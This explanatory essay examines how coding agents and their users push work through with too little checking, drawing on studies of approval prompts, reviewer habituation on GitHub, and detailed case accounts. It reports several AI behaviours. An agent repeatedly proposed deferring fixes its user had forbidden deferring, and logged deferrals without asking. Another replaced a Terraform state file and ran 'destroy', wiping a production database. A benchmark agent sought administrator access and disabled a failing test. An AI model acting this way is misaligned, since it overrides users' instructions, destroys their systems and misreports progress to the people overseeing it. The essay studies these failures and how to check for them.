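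The experiment compared the classifier with ordinary testers, and a careful reviewer might do much better than they did. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". In August, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

More importantly for mutual momentum, the test covered dangerous commands, not wrong results. The shop's agent could introduce the double discount by editing project files and running the existing tests, without any dangerous commands. Under the rules Anthropic described in March, the classifier would not have reviewed those edits. Manual mode would have shown the owner each edit before the agent made it, although an owner in a hurry might have approved them all.

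### Whether fewer prompts mean less oversight

Permission prompts may also help users notice that the agent is working on the wrong problem, since they have to stop even to approve a harmless command. Anthropic's experiment did not measure this benefit. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent of developers said they stepped in when the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34 percent did so because of a risky command. Removing the prompts removes some chances to notice these mistakes, though Wu and colleagues did not ask how often a prompt alerted the developer.

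Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides some evidence that users can supervise an agent without approving each step. New users of Claude Code automatically approved all its actions in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic suggests that experienced users have switched from approving each step to monitoring the agent and intervening when necessary.

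The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who find the agent useful are more likely to reach 750 sessions. Longer turns could also raise the rate. A user who interrupts once per hour of the agent's work would interrupt 5 percent of three-minute turns and 9 percent of 5.4-minute turns, without watching any more closely. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users leave more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted.

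Users also don't always interrupt an agent to check its work. According to Claude's own classification of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32 percent. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so some of these users may have interrupted more out of impatience than careful supervision. In 7 percent, users wanted to take the next step themselves, which could include testing the result.

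The agent can also stop to ask a question, even in auto mode. In the February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. These questions can catch a misunderstanding only if the agent recognises that it is unsure.

The February study also describes people who chose automatic approval, many after long experience with the agent. Now that auto mode is the default, beginners start without most approval prompts and may not yet know when to interrupt. An experiment could randomly assign new users to manual or auto mode, have the agent pursue a harmless but wrong approach, and measure how long each group takes to stop it.

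## Reviewers of agents' code over seven months

Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse a dangerous command as a session went on. People who review agents' pull requests may relax similarly over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looks for this in 11,429 reviews by 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study covers only the human side of mutual momentum, and the reviewer is often a colleague of the agent's user rather than the user.

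### More approvals and fewer comments

The reviews date from the first seven months of 2025 and come from public projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's version of a bookmark. Each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as Copilot, Devin and Codex. A reviewer can approve a pull request, request changes or only comment. Yu and colleagues put each person's reviews in chronological order and compared the early half with the late half. They also divided each person's reviews into tenths.

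| Measure | Comparison | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved | Halves | 30.1% | 36.8% |
| Reviews that approved | First and last tenth | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | First and last tenth | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | First and last tenth | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Median wait for a review | Halves | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours |

The two approval figures differ mainly because they measure the same gradual rise over different distances. The midpoints of the two halves are five tenths apart, while the first and last tenths are nine apart. If approval rose in a straight line, a 14.5-point gap between the first and last tenths would mean a gap of about 8 points between the halves, not far from the actual 6.7. The two comparisons may also cover different people. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the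 same data, reports almost identical figures for the tenths but bases them on only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews.

Reviewers also varied a lot around the average. About 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent less approving, and 20 percent did not change.

Most reviews without an approval contained only comments, and one pull request can receive several reviews before someone approves it. An approval rate of 30 percent therefore does not mean that reviewers rejected 70 percent of pull requests. The early half had one approval for every 3.3 reviews, and the late half had one for every 2.7. Reviewers may have accepted about the same share of pull requests in both halves, but after fewer rounds of comments in the late half.

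### Trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from good results that agents deserved more trust, they may have had a growing backlog, or they may have become habituated, inspecting less closely because repeated approvals had no bad consequences. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload, mainly because comments fell by 22 percent while approvals rose. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would approve more often but inspect as closely as before.

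This argument is weak because a reviewer who correctly believes defects have become rarer has good reason to check less, and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on.

Much of the fall in comments could follow from the rise in approvals, so it may not be separate evidence. Suppose approvals never included comments on specific lines, while all other reviews averaged 1.4. In the first tenth, 72.1 percent of reviews were not approvals, which gives 1.01 comments per review. In the last tenth, 57.6 percent were not, which gives 0.81, close to the observed 0.79. This is an extreme case, because some approvals do include comments.

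Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that people who took part in reviews of agents' code often used their comments to steer the agent rather than evaluate the code. A team that learned to give an agent better instructions at the start would need fewer such comments later.

The comments people did write stayed much the same. In *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, their average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last, and they did not become significantly less specific or less varied. The researchers had expected habituated reviewers to write vaguer comments.

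A backlog is the simplest explanation for the longer wait between a pull request's opening and its review. This wait does not measure reading time. If two pull requests each sit unread for 13 hours, and one then gets a ten-second glance while the other gets a careful half-hour review, their waits are about the same.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on backlog. It covers a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, pull requests had tripled but the number of reviewers had grown by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median reviewer commented on about three reviews a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. These reviewers seem to have kept doing the same amount of careful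 work and let the rest through. Habituation alone would probably have reduced the careful reviews too.

Developers' own accounts also point to workload. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large company and asked some of them how reviewing had changed since colleagues began writing code with AI. Forty-seven percent said they more often reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted, and 19 percent said they did so less often. Forty-two percent more often felt pressure to review faster, and 13 percent felt it less often. Habit alone would not necessarily make reviewers feel that their reviews had fallen short. But 53 percent also said they had less patience and focus for reviewing, which could come from workload, habit or both. People may also find it easier to blame their workload than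 their habits.

Backlog could also lead to habituation, if reviewers who start skimming because of a long queue hear of no problems and keep doing it.

### What the controls can exclude

Agents improved during 2025, so approval might have risen only because later code was better. For 343 of the reviewers, Yu and colleagues estimated separately how approval changed with the reviewer's experience and with the date. Approval rose with experience for 65 percent and with the date for only 46 percent. This is evidence against a steady improvement that reached every reviewer at the same time. However, experience and the date increase together, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews, very few for separating their effects. The analysis also cannot exclude improvements that come with experience, such as learning which tasks suit an agent.

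The researchers also checked whether later pull requests were smaller and therefore easier to approve. The median number of changed lines stayed almost the same, which rules out the simplest form of this explanation. Later pull requests could still have been easier to approve if, for example, more of them changed documentation rather than payment code, or if they contained fewer errors.

In January 2025, 30.7 percent of reviews of agents' pull requests and 37.8 percent of reviews of people's in the same projects were approvals. By June, the figure for people had fallen to 29.1 percent, and the figure for agents was about 10 points higher. Reviewers are unlikely to have become more lenient in general, because they would then have approved more of people's code too. But the same pattern would appear if agents had improved, or if developers had given agents more of the simple tasks and left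 people with work that was harder to approve. The comparison also covers whole groups of reviews, because only 26 reviewers had enough reviews of agents' code in both periods to compare them individually.

The last control uses 108 people who had reviewed the work of at least two agents. Their approval rates rose by 8.7 to 9.8 points for Codex, Copilot and Devin. An improvement in one agent alone could not explain this, but all of the agents received updates that year and may have improved together. Almost none of these people had reviewed two agents often enough for a direct comparison. Among all repeat reviewers, only the rise for Copilot (9.1 points) was clearly distinguishable from zero. The estimates were 3.8 points for Devin, 1.8 for Codex and −1.4 for Cursor, all with wide margins of error.

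None of these controls measures the quality of the approved code, which matters most. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 of every 100 pull requests are defective at first, and reviewers stop 12 of those and approve the other 88 pull requests. Later they approve 94. This could happen because the agent now produces only 10 defective pull requests and reviewers still stop 60 percent of them, so 4 get through instead of 8. It could also happen because the agent still produces 20 and reviewers now stop only 30 percent, so 14 get through. To tell these cases apart, researchers could have experts count the defects in a sample of approved pull requests without telling them which approvals were early and which were late.

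### Who counts as the author

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) directly compared reviews of agents' and people's pull requests. They built a theory of code review from the articles and Reddit threads that the title refers to, and analysed the histories of 2,860 public projects that contained both kinds of pull request.

Agents' pull requests were merged faster and with less discussion than people's. In May 2025, the median time to merge was about 20 minutes for agents' work and 5 hours for people's. By early 2026, it had risen to 2 to 3 hours for agents and about 8 for people. Half of the agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 38 percent of people's.

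Some studies have found that agents' code gets more discussion, not less. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8 percent more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 percent more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjustment for size.

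It is even harder to tell whether review became less independent. The table shows who took part in reviewing the average project's pull requests. For an agent's pull request, "only the author" means only the person who invoked the agent.

| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
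| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether agents' code gets more independent review than people's depends on who counts as its author. Someone other than the author reviewed 48.0 percent of people's pull requests. For agents' pull requests, the share was 25.4 percent if the person who invoked the agent is the author, and 65.5 percent if the agent is, because that person then counts as an independent reviewer.

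Agarwal and colleagues consider both ways of counting defensible. The first is more useful for studying mutual momentum. The web shop owner did not write the discount code, but she wanted it finished, so her approval is a weaker check than that of a colleague with no stake in the feature.

The share of agents' merged pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 12 percent in February 2026, slightly below the share for people's pull requests. Agarwal and colleagues contrast this with the habituation that Yu and colleagues reported, but both findings can be true, because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes less demanding. Yu and colleagues' data also end in July 2025, before most of this decline. Some projects also seem to have skipped reviews selectively. Agents' changes to tests went without human review 69 percent of the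 time, compared with 25 percent for their bug fixes.

The method of averaging can affect results as much as the definition of an author. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that review rates in busy AI research projects differed between pull requests with and without signs of AI use. The difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the data by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it.

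### Whether lighter review lets more defects through

Light review of agents' code is common. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests from agents. Whether light review does harm depends on what happens after the merge, and few studies connect review to later outcomes.

The most direct evidence comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), which looked for later pull requests that corrected a specific problem in an agent's merged work. Of 4,505 merged pull requests from agents, 4.5 percent received such a fix within 30 days. In the same projects and period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' work as for people's (margin of error 1.10 to 2.39).

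Across all projects, the agents' pull requests that later needed a fix had received slightly less review time and fewer review items, such as comments. Within the same project, however, a pull request with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix, and review time made no significant difference.

More review presumably did not cause the defects. Difficult changes attract more comments and also contain more mistakes, so a simple comparison can make careful review look harmful. The comparison across projects can also mislead, because projects that review lightly may differ in the kind of code they accept or in how they record fixes. A project that neither reviews nor tests its code carefully may record few fixes because its defects go unnoticed.

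He and colleagues followed one company as its code review became lighter. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, but the share of reverts, in which developers undo a merged change, did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the weeks after merging AI-written code. These results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they do not show that the missing human comments were useless. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent over the same period, and those reviews may have caught some of the same problems. Many defects also never lead to a revert, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) points out that developers sometimes undo changes for other reasons, such as a redesign.

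Other studies compare defects in agents' and people's code without separating light from careful review, and several find no disadvantage for agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that developers reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as people's. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the changes that introduced them and found slightly lower rates for agents. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), which covers more than 60 million bug fixes, AI-written changes came just before a fix to the same file less often than chance would predict. These results make it more plausible that some of the rising approval was justified.

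Studies of code quality give less reason to trust approval. *The Quiet Contributions* (2026) examined agents' pull requests that had received no comments. Developers merged many that made the code more complex and added quality problems, and the accepted and rejected requests were similar on these measures. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that a merge is not a reliable sign of quality. However, automated scanners mostly flag code that is hard to maintain rather than code that gives wrong results.

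### Reviewers who did not ask for the work

The reviewer of a pull request often did not ask for the work and may see it only hours later, whereas the user in a live session asked for it, watches it arrive and often has the next request ready. Rising approval among reviewers is therefore better evidence of habituation than of eagerness to finish. Reviewers may be eager to clear a queue, but they can do so without caring whether a given feature works.

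In Agarwal and colleagues' data, though, the only person to examine an agent's pull request often appears to be the one who invoked the agent. Yu and colleagues did not separate reviewers who had requested the work from those who had not. If approval rose faster among those who had requested it, that would suggest that wanting the result adds to the effect of habituation.

An author's hurry can also affect a reviewer who has no stake in the work. One developer told Newman and colleagues that people who send pull requests are in a rush: "they want an approval, they don't want a review."

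## Two projects: one user who kept saying no, and one lost database

Counts of approvals and comments leave out what a user and an agent write to each other before work goes through. Two developers published detailed accounts of such exchanges in 2026. Alexey Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, described an agent that deleted the live database behind his online courses. Andrew Stellman, in a July article for O'Reilly Radar, described an agent that kept trying to postpone work he wanted done immediately. Stellman's account is mainly about the agent's side of mutual momentum and the effort a user needs to resist it, while Grigorev's covers both sides.

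### Six weeks of proposals to defer

Stellman maintains the Quality Playbook, a free set of instructions that helps coding agents find bugs. He was preparing version 1.5.6 with Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that planned the work, passed instructions to a separate worker agent and reviewed its work. He alone set the schedule, so there was no deadline. He had told the agent that every outstanding fix would go into the current release.

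The agent nevertheless proposed releasing what was ready and moving the rest to a next version that nobody had planned. Stellman refused, and a few minutes later it proposed the same thing again. A search of about six weeks of his chat history turned up more than a dozen such episodes. In five of them, the agent proposed deferring work while his rule was still in the conversation.

The clearest example came when the agent checked whether 1.5.6 was ready. It found four new items and listed some under "Acceptable to defer to v1.5.7". In the same message, it quoted the user's rule as "fix everything in v1.5.6, no v1.5.7 deferrals" and offered to fix three of the items, so it had not lost the instruction in a long conversation. The worker agent, which had a separate memory, also listed deferral as an option while noting that the rule excluded it.

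These messages were more honest than the false completion reports in other sessions, because the agent named the unfinished work and Stellman could read about the deferral and refuse it. In a worse episode, the agent said it would defer two concerns from a code review unless he wanted them fixed now, then recorded both as "deferred to v1.5.8" in the same response. He had no chance to answer, and a user who skimmed that message would have missed the decision.

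A user can refuse one proposal in a few seconds but needs constant attention to refuse them all. If a user had, hypothetically, a 95 percent chance of catching each unwanted proposal, independently of the others, the chance of catching 13 in a row would be about 51 percent. Stellman did not measure his effort, but he writes that after a few weeks users stop noticing that they are tired.

He was also more alert than most users. That April, he had warned in O'Reilly Radar's *AI Is Writing Our Code Faster Than We Can Verify It* that developers release features before fully reviewing them.

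The count of episodes is rough because Stellman had the agent itself search the chat history, and it may have missed some episodes or included doubtful ones. He also gives no figure for how often the agent followed the rule.

### Three names for the behaviour

Stellman first called the behaviour "deferral pressure", meaning the agent moved unfinished work into a future release so the current one could close.

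The term "velocity pressure" came from the agent. When Stellman asked it for a retrospective, it listed five causes of the trouble, including a self-imposed pressure to hand over ready-to-run scripts when it should have told him to verify something first. Stellman took this as a broader push to ship and wrap up, with deferral as one example. Of the three ideas, velocity pressure is the closest to the pull toward completion.

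Stellman arrived at the final name, continuation pressure, by giving the whole transcript to a fresh chat as a file. The chat replied that every response delivered a complete piece of work and left another action for the user to approve. The agent seemed to be in a hurry when that action was a release, and seemed to be deferring work when it concerned what the release should include. Stellman then questioned several of his other chats, including one about planning a course, and found the same pattern. They offered him only things the agent could do next, never the option of waiting.

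The agent's explanations of its own behaviour are weak evidence for any of these ideas. Stellman cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. They found that models' explanations of their answers were plausible but left out the influence that had changed those answers. He therefore told the agent to label each claim as either something it could reread in the transcript or a guess about a cause.

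That was a sensible precaution, but he still assumed the behaviour when he asked, "What specifically is causing you to keep putting velocity pressure on me?" The agent rejected his theory that it paid too much attention to the most recent messages. This suggests that it was not simply agreeing with him, but it had no better access to the real cause when it disagreed. The agent in the fresh chat had no earlier statements of its own to defend, but it had read the first chat's self-examination, so its diagnosis was not independent either.

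The transcripts are better evidence because they show the agent quoting the rule and proposing an exception to it in the same message, which a reader can accept without any theory of why it happened. However, Stellman selected the published excerpts from a much longer record.

### Continuing the work or closing the list

Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher at King's College London, read a draft of Stellman's article and suggested a different explanation. She thinks the agent "can't leave a loop open", where a loop is anything unresolved. She described the invented release as "a place to put open items so they stop counting as open". The same tendency would explain why the agent answered its own question instead of waiting for Stellman. The one exception is the conversation itself, which the agent keeps open by ending each message with a new offer.

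Soto's explanation fits the deferrals better. An agent driven never to stop should have worked through the long list of fixes its user wanted, but this one kept proposing to do fewer. Her exception for the conversation is less convincing. A tendency to close everything should also produce clean endings to conversations, and she seems to have made the exception only because the agent didn't produce them. Stellman thinks both explanations are probably right and that Soto's is more fundamental.

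Two ordinary habits could also explain what he saw. Software teams routinely postpone minor fixes to a later version, and AI assistants often end a message by offering more help. An agent could have learned each habit separately in training, rather than having a single tendency that produced both. Expecting another version was not strange either, since the package page for Stellman's *Quality Playbook* now lists version 1.5.8. But he had explicitly ruled out deferrals, and the agent was wrong to ignore that even if postponing fixes is common.

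To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could give an agent a task in which all that remains is a question only an absent customer can answer. If Soto is right, the agent should tend to answer the question itself or relabel it as settled. If continuation pressure is the better description, the agent should leave the question open and propose new work.

### From banned phrases to a resting state

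Stellman first required scripts capable of destroying something to include a safety pause. This rule dealt with one kind of failure but had no effect on the deferrals. He then banned closing offers of the form "want me to X", but replaced the ban within a day, so he barely tested it. He replaced it partly because the agent predicted that it would switch to wording such as "your call", but that prediction is weak evidence, like the agent's other statements about itself.

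He had better evidence from an earlier episode, in which the agent called postponed work "carry-forward". When he asked what the term meant, the agent replied, "I was inventing a phantom future release to defer work into." Within a day, it had deferred 11 of 15 findings from a code review. The next morning, it used a rule against postponing bugs to argue for postponing them openly. It proposed a release with seven known bugs listed for later, and called the alternative "the silent-deferral pattern we've been disciplined against".

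An agent can obey a phrase ban without changing its behaviour, because it can word the same offer in many ways. Stellman's current rule describes how a response should end: "End responses at the resting state, not at queued work." After finishing work, the agent must not propose a specific next action for the user, announce future work on its own authority, or leave its own work waiting for a signal. If it needs direction, it should ask, and if the next step is to act, it should act. Otherwise it should stop at "done". This makes stopping a successful outcome, as did the FixedBench instruction that allowed agents to report that a bug was absent and change nothing.

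Stellman has used the rule for hundreds of turns of planning, code review and writing, and the old endings have not come back. Soto had written nearly the same rule for herself months earlier. Neither of them can tell how much of the improvement comes from the rule, because both now recognise the pattern early and may avoid it. Stellman also reports that he has seen the pressure reappear in other work, in a place the rule does not cover. A fairer trial would run the same tasks with and without the rule, and someone who did not know which runs used it would count the deferrals.

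Even if the rule works, it does not make the agent verify anything, and it could suppress a useful warning. As written, the rule would forbid the web shop's agent from ending with "Try a discount code on the live page before you announce this," because that is a specific next action for the user.

### How moving a website led to a deleted database

Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free courses in data engineering and machine learning. In February 2026, he wanted to move a newer project's website to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where the course platform already ran. He managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources to match a written configuration.

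Terraform records the resources it manages in a state file. Its "plan" command lists the changes it would make, "apply" makes them, and "destroy" removes everything the configuration manages. HashiCorp's official description, *terraform destroy command*, says that users will not typically want to destroy long-lived parts of a production system, but that the command is convenient for cleaning up temporary ones.

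Claude Code advised Grigorev to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He put them together anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev started at about 10 p.m. on February 26, on a new computer. The state file was still on his old one, so Terraform behaved as if none of his infrastructure existed. He let the agent run "plan" and "apply" without reviewing the plan himself. Then he saw a long list of resources being created, realised this made no sense, and stopped the agent. By then it had created some duplicates.

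He told the agent to find the new resources and delete only those. Meanwhile, he fetched the old Terraform folder, including the state file, from his old computer. He thought the cleanup was finished and pointed the agent to the folder so it could compare the two sets of resources. He did not notice that the agent then replaced the current state file with the old one. From that point, Terraform's record covered the real course platform.

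But the cleanup was not finished. The agent wrote that it could not complete the deletion with its current method and would use "destroy" instead, which would be "cleaner and simpler". This reasoning would have been sound if the state file had listed only the duplicates. Grigorev found it logical and did not intervene. At about 11 p.m., the command removed the database, the network, the load balancers and the rest of the platform. He found out when he looked at the course site and it was down.

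According to phoenixNAP's *terraform destroy Command*, Terraform normally gives one more warning before deleting anything, by listing everything it is about to remove and waiting for the user to type "yes". Grigorev's timeline attributes the loss to an "auto-approve" command, which skips that confirmation. A list would have included the production database, but he does not mention reading one.

He later told the story again in an interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and some details changed.

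| Moment | Grigorev's post | Later interview |
|---|---|---|
| The unexpected list | The list was long, and he stopped the agent | It had about a hundred resources instead of five or six, and the agent was already creating them because he had turned off permission prompts |
| Instructions for the cleanup | Delete only the new resources | Delete only the new resources, and show him the list first |
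| Before "destroy" | The agent announced the command, and he let it run | The agent suggested the command, and he thought, "Let's nuke it" |

The last difference affects how we judge the user's part. In the post, Grigorev failed to interrupt, whereas in the interview he liked the faster method. If he asked to see a list before any deletion, as the interview suggests, the agent either showed him one or ignored the instruction, and neither account makes clear which.

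### How the data came back

The automatic backups had disappeared from Grigorev's account along with the database. In the interview, he says he had not known this could happen. A setting determines whether AWS keeps these backups after a customer deletes a database. AWS's *Retaining automated backups* explains how to keep them and strongly suggests taking a final copy as well. If customers do not keep the backups, AWS deletes those stored in the same region and warns that they cannot be recovered.

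Grigorev was luckier than that warning implies. Around midnight, he upgraded to a support plan that added about 10 percent to his AWS bill, and the support staff found a copy that he could not see. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion, which brought the students' homework back online. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. During the wait, he had to consider that the records of older courses might be gone for good.

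He then moved the state file to shared storage, turned on deletion protection and created backups outside Terraform's control. Every night, an automatic process restores the latest backup to a new database and checks that it can be read. He no longer lets agents run Terraform commands, and instead reads each plan and runs the commands himself. In the interview, he says he gave the new site its own Terraform project but kept it in the same AWS account because a second account seemed like too much overhead for one person.

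### Whether momentum or ordinary faults explain the loss

The table considers one change at a time to show how much each fault contributed.

| If Grigorev had | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Kept the state file in shared storage | There would have been no duplicates to clean up |
| Read a list of what "destroy" would remove | He would have seen the production database on it |
| Turned on deletion protection in AWS | The database would probably have survived, though other parts of the platform could still have gone |
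| Kept an independent backup | The platform would still have gone down, but he could have restored the data himself |

Three of these four changes concern how he had set up the system before that evening, so ordinary faults explain most of the damage. They explain why one command could destroy so much and why recovery depended on Amazon. A human assistant with the same permissions could have caused the same loss.

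They do not explain why the command ran. The agent proposed a quicker method, the user agreed, and neither checked what the state file contained, although either could have. This fits mutual momentum. The evidence that Grigorev was in a hurry is thinner, consisting mainly of the disabled prompts and his remark about nuking the duplicates. He also believed that only duplicates would be deleted, and a patient user with the same belief might have agreed. His decision to carry on after the unexpected list resembles a pilot's plan continuation error, except that he did stop to find out what was wrong.

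Reading the list would have been worthwhile. Suppose it took two minutes and would certainly have exposed the problem. If we count only the 24 hours of downtime as the loss, and weigh a minute of downtime the same as a minute of reading, the check is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong deletion is above 2/1,440, or about 0.14 percent. The chance was surely higher than that, because Terraform had already worked from the wrong state once that evening.

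Most accounts blame the user. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* attributes the loss to improper supervision, and Grigorev calls it his own fault. Nolan (2026) points out in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that users can make Claude Code ask for permission before it acts. But the agent also made a serious mistake when it swapped the state file and then ran a command that was safe only with the previous file. Grigorev says in the interview that he would not have done this by hand, because he knows exactly what the command does.

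These articles rely on Grigorev's own account, so their agreement adds little evidence. Summaries can also omit important details. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that he lost 2.5 years of data, although AWS restored it.

### What each user could see

Stellman knew his own rule, so he could recognise a deferral from the agent's message alone. Saying no took effort and patience, but no investigation. Grigorev's decision depended on a file that had changed without his noticing. The agent's message looked reasonable, so reading it more carefully would have helped only if doing so had prompted him to look at the file or the list of resources.

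The accounts also disagree about whether agents ever push back. Stellman's agent told him that its outputs do not push back against a user's "yes". Claude Code did push back when Grigorev wanted to combine the two projects, and he overruled it. Agents may be more likely to question a plan at the start than to interrupt their own work later, but two accounts are too few to establish that, and the evidence from Stellman's is an agent's description of itself.

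These accounts show that an agent can quote a rule while proposing to break it, and that one command can remove a platform together with its backups. They don't show how often either happens, because developers rarely write articles about cleanups that went well. The causes are also hard to separate, since Stellman changed his rule and became more watchful at the same time, and Grigorev's faults all came together on one night.

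Grigorev also wrote his account in hindsight, knowing which file mattered, so the warning signs stand out more than they would have at 11 p.m. The complete session log would be more useful than another retelling because it could show whether the agent ever displayed the production database in a list, who first suggested "destroy", and how many seconds Grigorev had to stop the command.

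## Checks that do not depend on the user or the agent wanting them

The nightly backup test that Grigorev set up after losing his database runs even when he is in a hurry. Few checks on an agent's work are as easy to automate, but researchers and companies have tried several ways to make checking depend less on someone's willingness to do it. Some change what the agent can do when it is stuck, others use a different model to determine when the work is finished, and others change how the user reviews it. Most experiments cover only the agent's side or only the user's.

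### Giving the agent a legitimate way to stop

*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would stop sooner if they had a tool for asking a human for help. Its benchmark, ImpasseBench, takes 102 solvable bug-fixing tasks and adds one of twelve blockers. Six blockers, such as a read-only source folder, require outside help. Three prevent testing but still let the agent edit code, two disappear if the agent tries again, and in the last the reported bug is already gone. The researchers collected 19,371 runs from eight models, with a limit of 80 steps per run.

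To tell whether an agent gave up too early or carried on too long, the benchmark marks the step at which the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. For each blocker, the researchers wrote a card, hidden from the agent, that lists the observations and repair attempts that count as enough. A program compares every command and its output with the card and marks the first step at which the list is complete. If a software package is missing, for example, the list includes a failed installation as well as an import error, because an agent that has seen only the import error might still be able to install the package.

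In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix code in a folder that only an administrator could change. By step 5, the system had blocked its edit, shown that an administrator owned the file, and blocked its attempt to change the permissions. The agent went on to seek administrator access and disable the failing test, and stopped only when it ran out of steps.

The table shows the results for the six blockers that required outside help.

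| Measure | Without the help tool | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used up all their steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Mean tool calls after the evidence was sufficient | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps of that point | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after that point, such as guessing a password | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by submitting their work as unverified. The tool made asking for help a recognised outcome, much as Stellman's resting-state rule made stopping one. It also came with instructions about when to use it, so the experiment cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions.

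The effect varied between models. The share of runs that used up all their steps fell by 73 percentage points for Kimi K2.5, but Qwen3-Coder 30B asked for help in only 19.7 percent of its runs with these blockers. The researchers therefore added a monitor outside the agent for Qwen3-Coder 30B. When the monitor detects certain combinations of errors, it reminds the agent to consider what work is still possible and offers a partly completed request for help.

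On 102 new tasks with blockers that required outside help, the monitor raised the share of runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3 to 42.5 percent. When the agent asked, a script removed the blocker and let it continue, and the share of runs that ended in a successful repair rose from 7.6 to 21.8 percent. Assuming that only runs that asked for help could succeed, about half of those runs succeeded both with and without the monitor, which matches the model's success rate on unblocked tasks. The gain therefore seems to come from the agent asking for help more often, and it depended on the agent getting that help immediately.

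The help tool also had drawbacks. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent gave up on a temporary fault without changing any code, although the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Of the requests for help, 35.7 percent did not fully describe what the agent had already done and tested, so the person taking over would have had to work that out.

All the blockers that required outside help produced errors the agent could see. A misread requirement produces no such error, so the web shop's agent would have had no reason to use the tool. The tool also helped less with blockers that prevented only testing, raising the share of runs with an appropriate ending by 8.5 percentage points, compared with 35.4 points for blockers that required outside help.

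### Letting a different model decide when the work is done

An agent will not ask for help with a mistake it has not detected, but a separate model may detect it. Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* describes Claude Code's /goal command, which lets the user set a completion condition, such as "all tests in test/auth pass". After each turn, once any background work has finished, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model (Claude Haiku by default) for evaluation.

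The evaluator decides whether the condition is met, not yet met or impossible to meet. If it is not yet met, the agent starts another turn and uses the evaluator's reason as guidance. The other two verdicts end the goal.

The user sets the condition before seeing a result that looks finished, so impatience at the end is less likely to lower the standard. But the user has to choose a good condition, because the evaluator does not run commands or open files and judges only what the agent has put in the conversation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) points out that "Finish the project" is a poor condition because the agent can satisfy it by saying the project is finished.

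VentureBeat describes a code migration that appeared successful, but several parts had never been compiled, and it took days to discover this. An evaluator would probably have approved the migration if the only condition had been that the automated checks pass.

In the web shop, a second model could have approved the same mistake if the condition had been "discount codes work and all tests pass." For such conditions, Anthropic recommends a measurable end state, a stated way to prove it, and limits on what the agent may change. A better condition would be "a new test applies a code, reloads the checkout page twice and gets the same total each time, and no existing test has changed." This would expose the double discount, but only because the owner thought of reloading the page.

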